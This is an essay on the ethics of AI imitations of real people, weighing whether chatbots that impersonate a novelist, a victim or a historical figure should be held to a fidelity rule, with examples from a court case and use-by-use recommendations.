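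A duty of faithfulness might not last indefinitely after the person dies. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed a test for acceptable "digital duplicates", and Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* bases its own proposals on that test. Danaher and Nyholm think it plausible that people keep some interest after death in how others use their identity, and that this interest weakens with time. By analogy with copyright, they suggest a period of roughly 70 years.

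Danaher and Nyholm also consider a duplicate of John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher of liberty, that argues for tyranny or the subjection of women, both of which Mill opposed. They think that making one so long after his death would show a lack of ethical sensitivity but would not be strongly impermissible. If they are right, the main reason to keep an imitation of Mill faithful today is that an unfaithful one might mislead people about his views.

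### Honesty towards listeners

*How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes a case in which Doug makes a deepfake of Ethel laughing at Frank's racist jokes. Doug distorts several facts, including whether Ethel laughed, whether she had met Frank and whether she had agreed to be recorded. Hank then shares the video on social media. He deceives people, but he isn't dishonest, because he doesn't intentionally distort the facts as he understands them.

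A builder who believes that the novelist's chatbot is accurate resembles Hank. But a builder who has read the tests of digital twins knows that the chatbot's answers about laboratory-grown meat are largely guesses. If the chatbot still says "I distrust it" as confidently as it condemns advertising, that builder is closer to Doug, because the builder is knowingly misleading readers about how much anyone knows of the novelist's view.

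This argument assumes that readers take the answer as information about her. Somemight object that readers know the answer is a performance, and that nobody accuses historical novelists of lying when they invent dialogue. However, people don't usually read a historical novel to find out what a real person thought, while many users question an imitation for that purpose. The experiments with fake confessions also suggest that knowing something is fake doesn't stop it from influencing people.

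Still, the argument doesn't show that the system must refuse. Honesty requires that readers know what they are getting, and a label can tell them that an answer is a guess or that it contradicts the person's views, as in "She argued the opposite, but here is the case for advertising in her style." Honesty requires refusal only where a label won't work, for instance because people will share the answer without it.

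### What consent covers

Danaher and Nyholm's test has five conditions. They hold that making and using a duplicate is permissible if all of these are true:

- The person gives informed consent to its creation and continued use.
- It does at least a little good.
- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce its risks.
- The situation doesn't call for the real person.

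They offer these conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, so a duplicate that fails one may still be permissible. Faithfulness isn't one of the conditions, although they count poor representations of a person among the harms that makers should reduce. For consent to be informed, the person must know who is copying them and why, and must be able to try the duplicate before others use it. The person can withdraw consent later, and significant changes require new consent.

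These conditions suggest an argument for faithfulness. People can consent only to what they can foresee, and nobody can foresee thousands of answers. When the living novelist agrees to a chatbot, she can foresee only that it will talk roughly as she does. If it praises advertising, it has gone beyond what she agreed to.

But people often consent to things they can't predict. An author who gives a biographer complete freedom can't later object to a chapter because she didn't foresee it. By the same reasoning, someone who licenses a chatbot to imitate them, knowing that chatbots make mistakes, has accepted those mistakes.

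One good reply is that the biographer's opinions appear under the biographer's name, so the author isn't lending out her own voice. Another is that accepting a risk doesn't excuse carelessness, just as a patient who accepts the risks of surgery hasn't agreed to a surgeon who skips the scan. Consent therefore supports a duty to take reasonable care, but not a duty to guarantee faithfulness. Reasonable care includes checking an answer about advertising against forty years of essays. Predicting whether she believed in ghosts may be impossible, so the builder can't have a duty to get it right.

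Consent isn't always enough either. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician who consents to his campaign secretly ordering a fake recording of him attacking a minority. Because the recording is obviously fake, he can deny responsibility while winning votes. The recording may also be in character. It is wrong because it is intended to stir up hatred, which only the general policy could address.

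### Parody, criticism and thought experiments

Some valuable speech depends on showing people saying things they would never say. In 2018 a video appeared to show Barack Obama crudely insulting Donald Trump, until the screen split to reveal the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the words. The video was a warning to be careful about what to trust online, and it would have been a poor one if the imitated Obama had said only things the real Obama might say.

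De Ruiter considers three factors when judging a deepfake: whether the person would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. Peele's video does well on the last two, but Obama could have objected to it. If the person's objection always decided the matter, politicians could veto any satire that used their faces, which would give too much power to the people it is most important to satirize.

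Criticism and teaching also need the freedom to make an imitation say what the person never would, though a fidelity rule threatens them less. Suppose a student preparing for a debate asks an imitation of the novelist to make the best possible case for advertising. The novelist might have done this herself as an exercise at a festival. A rule that covers only claims presented as her own views can allow this, provided the answer makes clear that it is an exercise. This solution is harder to apply to parody, because the joke often depends on presenting the false claim as sincere.

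Defenders of a strict rule can point out that some people mistake satire for the real thing. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a fake video of Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. Although his mouth was out of sync and he ended by saying that the video was fake, some commenters on the party's Facebook page didn't realise it was, according to Rini and Cohen. Their confusion is a reason to keep a label visible throughout the video, but a weak reason to ban satire, which the legal exceptions for parody also protect.

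### Fixing people at their last recorded view

A fidelity rule can also prevent an imitation from reflecting how a person's views might have changed. The novelist opposed advertising until she died in 2016, but she might have changed her mind had she lived.

Suppose a writer who has long opposed advertising has a 1% chance each year of reversing her view. The chance that she has reversed it is about 10% after ten years and about 40% after fifty. If the imitation is meant to speak as if she had lived to 2026, a rule with a 5% threshold would no longer block praise for advertising. To keep blocking it, the builder would have to assume that she was less likely to change her mind than other people.

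The simplest answer is to have the imitation speak as the person would have in 2016. An imitation that says "I've come round to advertising" expresses an opinion the person could hold, but it also invents a change of mind and the experience that supposedly caused it.

Dating the record works less well for living people, because they change their minds. A system that relies on old books could block something the person it imitates said last month. The experts' mistake about Dennett's view of robots shows how easily this could happen. For a living person, the duty has to include updating the record.

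### Cleaning up someone's image

Whoever applies the rule also decides what counts as the person's character. Rights holders often prefer a pleasant imitation, and the scripted answer about Jack Kirby shows how hard it is to tell an attempt at accuracy from an attempt to protect a brand.

Suppose the novelist's letters are full of contempt for people from towns, and her estate tells the model's builder to leave this out because "she would never say that in public." The estate may be right, but it could also be using this as an excuse to hide something embarrassing.

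If the system blocks an invented insult but allows a flattering invention, such as an apology to town-dwellers, the estate is protecting her image. If the system blocks both, the estate is more likely to be protecting accuracy. Outsiders can check this if the company publishes a sample of refusals with the passages that justified them.

An estate can quietly remove unflattering material with or without a rule, but a published rule at least gives critics a standard to hold the estate to.

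### Giving the imitation too much authority

The most serious objection is that a fidelity rule may make people trust an imitation more than they should. In Herbold and colleagues' experiment, people rated ChatGPT's versions of public figures' answers as more authentic than the real ones. If people also learn that a checker removes everything the imitated person would never say, they may assume the person would have said whatever is left.

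Stacey Wales set a strict rule of faithfulness for the AI video of her brother, Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in an Arizona road-rage shooting. According to O’Grady (2026), in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, she left out anything she wasn't absolutely sure he would say. She didn't have him forgive the shooter, Gabriel Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether he would have.

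The figure in the video did say, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The judge then praised Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas". Wales says she had deliberately avoided claiming that her brother forgave Horcasitas, but the judge heard that claim and attributed it to her brother.

The state had evidence that the video was faithful. According to Bot Mutiny, the state argued that the video was consistent with a statement Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read in court. The appeals court was not persuaded, and said that the video erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice and opinions. The classicist Kathleen Coleman, who spoke on a panel with Wales in October 2026, objected that "nobody is ever completely predictable", however sure the scriptwriter is.

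Whether extra trust outweighs better accuracy depends on how many errors the rule removes:

false beliefs = wrong answers that readers see × share of those answers that they believe

Suppose an imitation without a checker gives 100 wrong answers and readers believe 40% of them, forming 40 false beliefs. The other figures in this table are also illustrative.

| Type of wrong answer | Checker stops | Readers still see | Share believed | False beliefs |
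|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the record | 80 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Record is silent | 10 | 90 | 50% | 45 |

The checker halves the number of false beliefs caused by answers that contradict the person's published work, even if readers now believe everything they see. When her work doesn't address a question, the checker removes so few errors that even a small rise in trust leaves readers with more false beliefs. This is a strong reason not to advertise a rule as covering everything the person "would never say". A company can truthfully promise that it checks answers against her published work, but it should add that it can't check answers her work doesn't address.

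Predictions of the novelist's views are weak on subjects her archive doesn't cover, which leads to a similar conclusion. A builder can't have a duty to block opinions she would have rejected if nobody can identify them. But the builder can know without predicting her views that her archive contains nothing about laboratory-grown meat, and so can have a duty to say so.

### Alternatives to refusing

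A system can often avoid misrepresenting someone without refusing to answer. The main alternatives solve different problems.

| Alternative | What it does well | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A label on each answer | Distinguishes guesses from documented views | Readers may remember the guess and forget the label, and copies can lose it |
| A narrow list of topics | Keeps the imitation to subjects the record covers | Errors within those topics, and harmless questions outside them |
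| Citing the record | Lets readers check the answer | A real passage may not support what the imitation says |
| "There is no record of my view" | Avoids inventing an opinion | Some readers may think the person had no view |
| Stepping out of character | Makes clear who is speaking | Interrupts the performance |

"There is no record of my view" is an odd thing to say, since people don't usually need a record to know what they think. The oddness is useful because it reminds the reader that the novelist isn't the one answering. The line works better in text than in a copy of her voice, where it could sound evasive.

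Citations probably help the most for the least effort. If the imitation links its answer on hedges to a 1994 essay, a reader can see the date, the context and any exaggeration. Failing to find a passage to cite is also a sign that the system should label its answer as a guess.

The Arizona court's decision shows that labels can be insufficient. The video opened with a disclosure, but the court wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error." Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that the error was presenting the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. The court did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video.

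When a lot depends on an answer, changing who speaks is usually better than labeling the imitation or having it refuse. Wales, for example, is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing. "Chris' sentiment does not change," she told 404 Media (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*).

### Six uses

These arguments don't support one rule for every imitation. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that people should treat digital duplicates as tools for particular contexts. Their framework includes harm and proportionality, and gives more weight to values such as transparency and authenticity in some fields than in others. The table applies the arguments to six uses.

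| Use | If the answer contradicts the record | If the record is silent | Which premise decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed public avatar | Refuse or correct it | Label it, but refuse endorsements | Listeners rely on the answer, and clips lose their labels |
| Clone acting for a living person | Refuse until the person confirms it | Refuse to commit the person without asking | Consent covers only what the person could foresee |
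| Bot for mourners | Label it, but refuse if the mourner may act on it | Label it | The mourner may take it as news about the dead person |
| Classroom figure | Refuse, except in a marked exercise | Label it and cite the nearest evidence | Pupils rely on it and can't easily check |
| Satire | Label it | Do nothing beyond the same label | The audience understands that the target isn't speaking |
| Research simulation | Do nothing during the study | Do nothing during the study | Nobody takes the output as the person's statement |

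The case for a fidelity rule is strongest for a licensed public avatar, because it has a large audience, often uses the person's voice or face, and looks official because of the licence. Its operator might object that visitors come for entertainment and would find constant labels tiresome. That is a reasonable objection for jokes and small talk, but a poor reason to allow an invented endorsement, which somebody can record and use to sell things.

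A clone that acts for a living person can commit them to things as well as misrepresent them. Tech Policy Press notes that such agents can advise and even negotiate for the person they represent. If the living novelist's clone negotiates her festival appearances, it might accept a fertiliser company as a sponsor. The clone should ask her first, because she is alive and can answer. If she says yes, her decision takes priority over what she wrote in forty years of essays.

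Even an accurate clone can overstep. Rini and Cohen discuss "Cat Person", a short story in which Margot tries to end things with Robert by ignoring his texts. A friend grabs her phone and tells him bluntly that she isn't interested. The message expresses what Margot feels, but she is horrified because she would never have put it that way. Likewise, a clone that correctly predicts that the novelist wants to drop her agent shouldn't send the email.

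She also needs a record of what the clone did, clearly separated from her own messages. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which people saw doctored photographs of themselves with brands they hadn't chosen. Many later said those brands were their favourites. If she skims the clone's emails, she may similarly begin to remember its opinions as her own.

**A bot for mourners** usually has one user, who knew the person and chose to use it. If a widow wants her husband's bot to compliment her cooking, which he always complained about, a stranger has little reason to forbid it. The case for refusing is stronger if she asks whether to sell the house and he had written many times that she should keep it. If the bot tells her to sell, she may follow the advice because it sounds like his.

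Requests for forgiveness need different treatment, because only the person being imitated can forgive. Suppose a son asks his dead father's bot to forgive him for missing his mother's funeral. Even if the bot predicts perfectly that the father would have forgiven him, its prediction isn't forgiveness. Danaher and Nyholm's last condition, that some situations call for the real person, applies here. Their example is a man who sends his duplicate to chat with his wife every evening. The bot should step out of character and tell the son what his father wrote about him. Refusing in character would be cruel, because it would sound as if his father was still angry.

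When an AI imitates someone for a class, that person may have died centuries ago, so their interests count for little. The pupils still have an interest in learning the truth. An imitation of Mill that defended tyranny as his sincere view would teach them something false. But they could learn a lot if it first said, "For this exercise, I'll argue against myself."

The duty is strictest for witnesses. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* applies Danaher and Nyholm's test to digital duplicates in Holocaust testimony. Testimony is valuable because it comes from someone who was there, and an imitation of a survivor damages that value if it invents a plausible detail about a camp. Holocaust deniers could also use the invented detail to cast doubt on real testimony. Such an imitation should select from what the survivor said and step out of character for everything else.

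Satire should be free to contradict its target's record, because that is often how it makes its point. But a fake confession attributed to a classmate isn't satire just because its maker found it funny. The label should be part of the picture or sound, so that it stays attached when the work is shared. The best argument for a stricter rule is that a living target may have to publicly deny having said the words. That matters more for a private person than for a president, who chose a job that involves answering critics.

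**A research simulation** should usually run without a fidelity rule, since its errors are part of what researchers want to measure. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contradict those of the person it imitates, and a checker stops 80% of those without blocking any good answers. Only about 2% of the remaining answers would be wrong, and the researchers would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy. The duty begins when someone publishes the output. A quotation under a volunteer's real name needs a label, though a table of error rates doesn't need one for each answer. If the quotation contradicts what the volunteer said, the researchers should print the real answer beside it.
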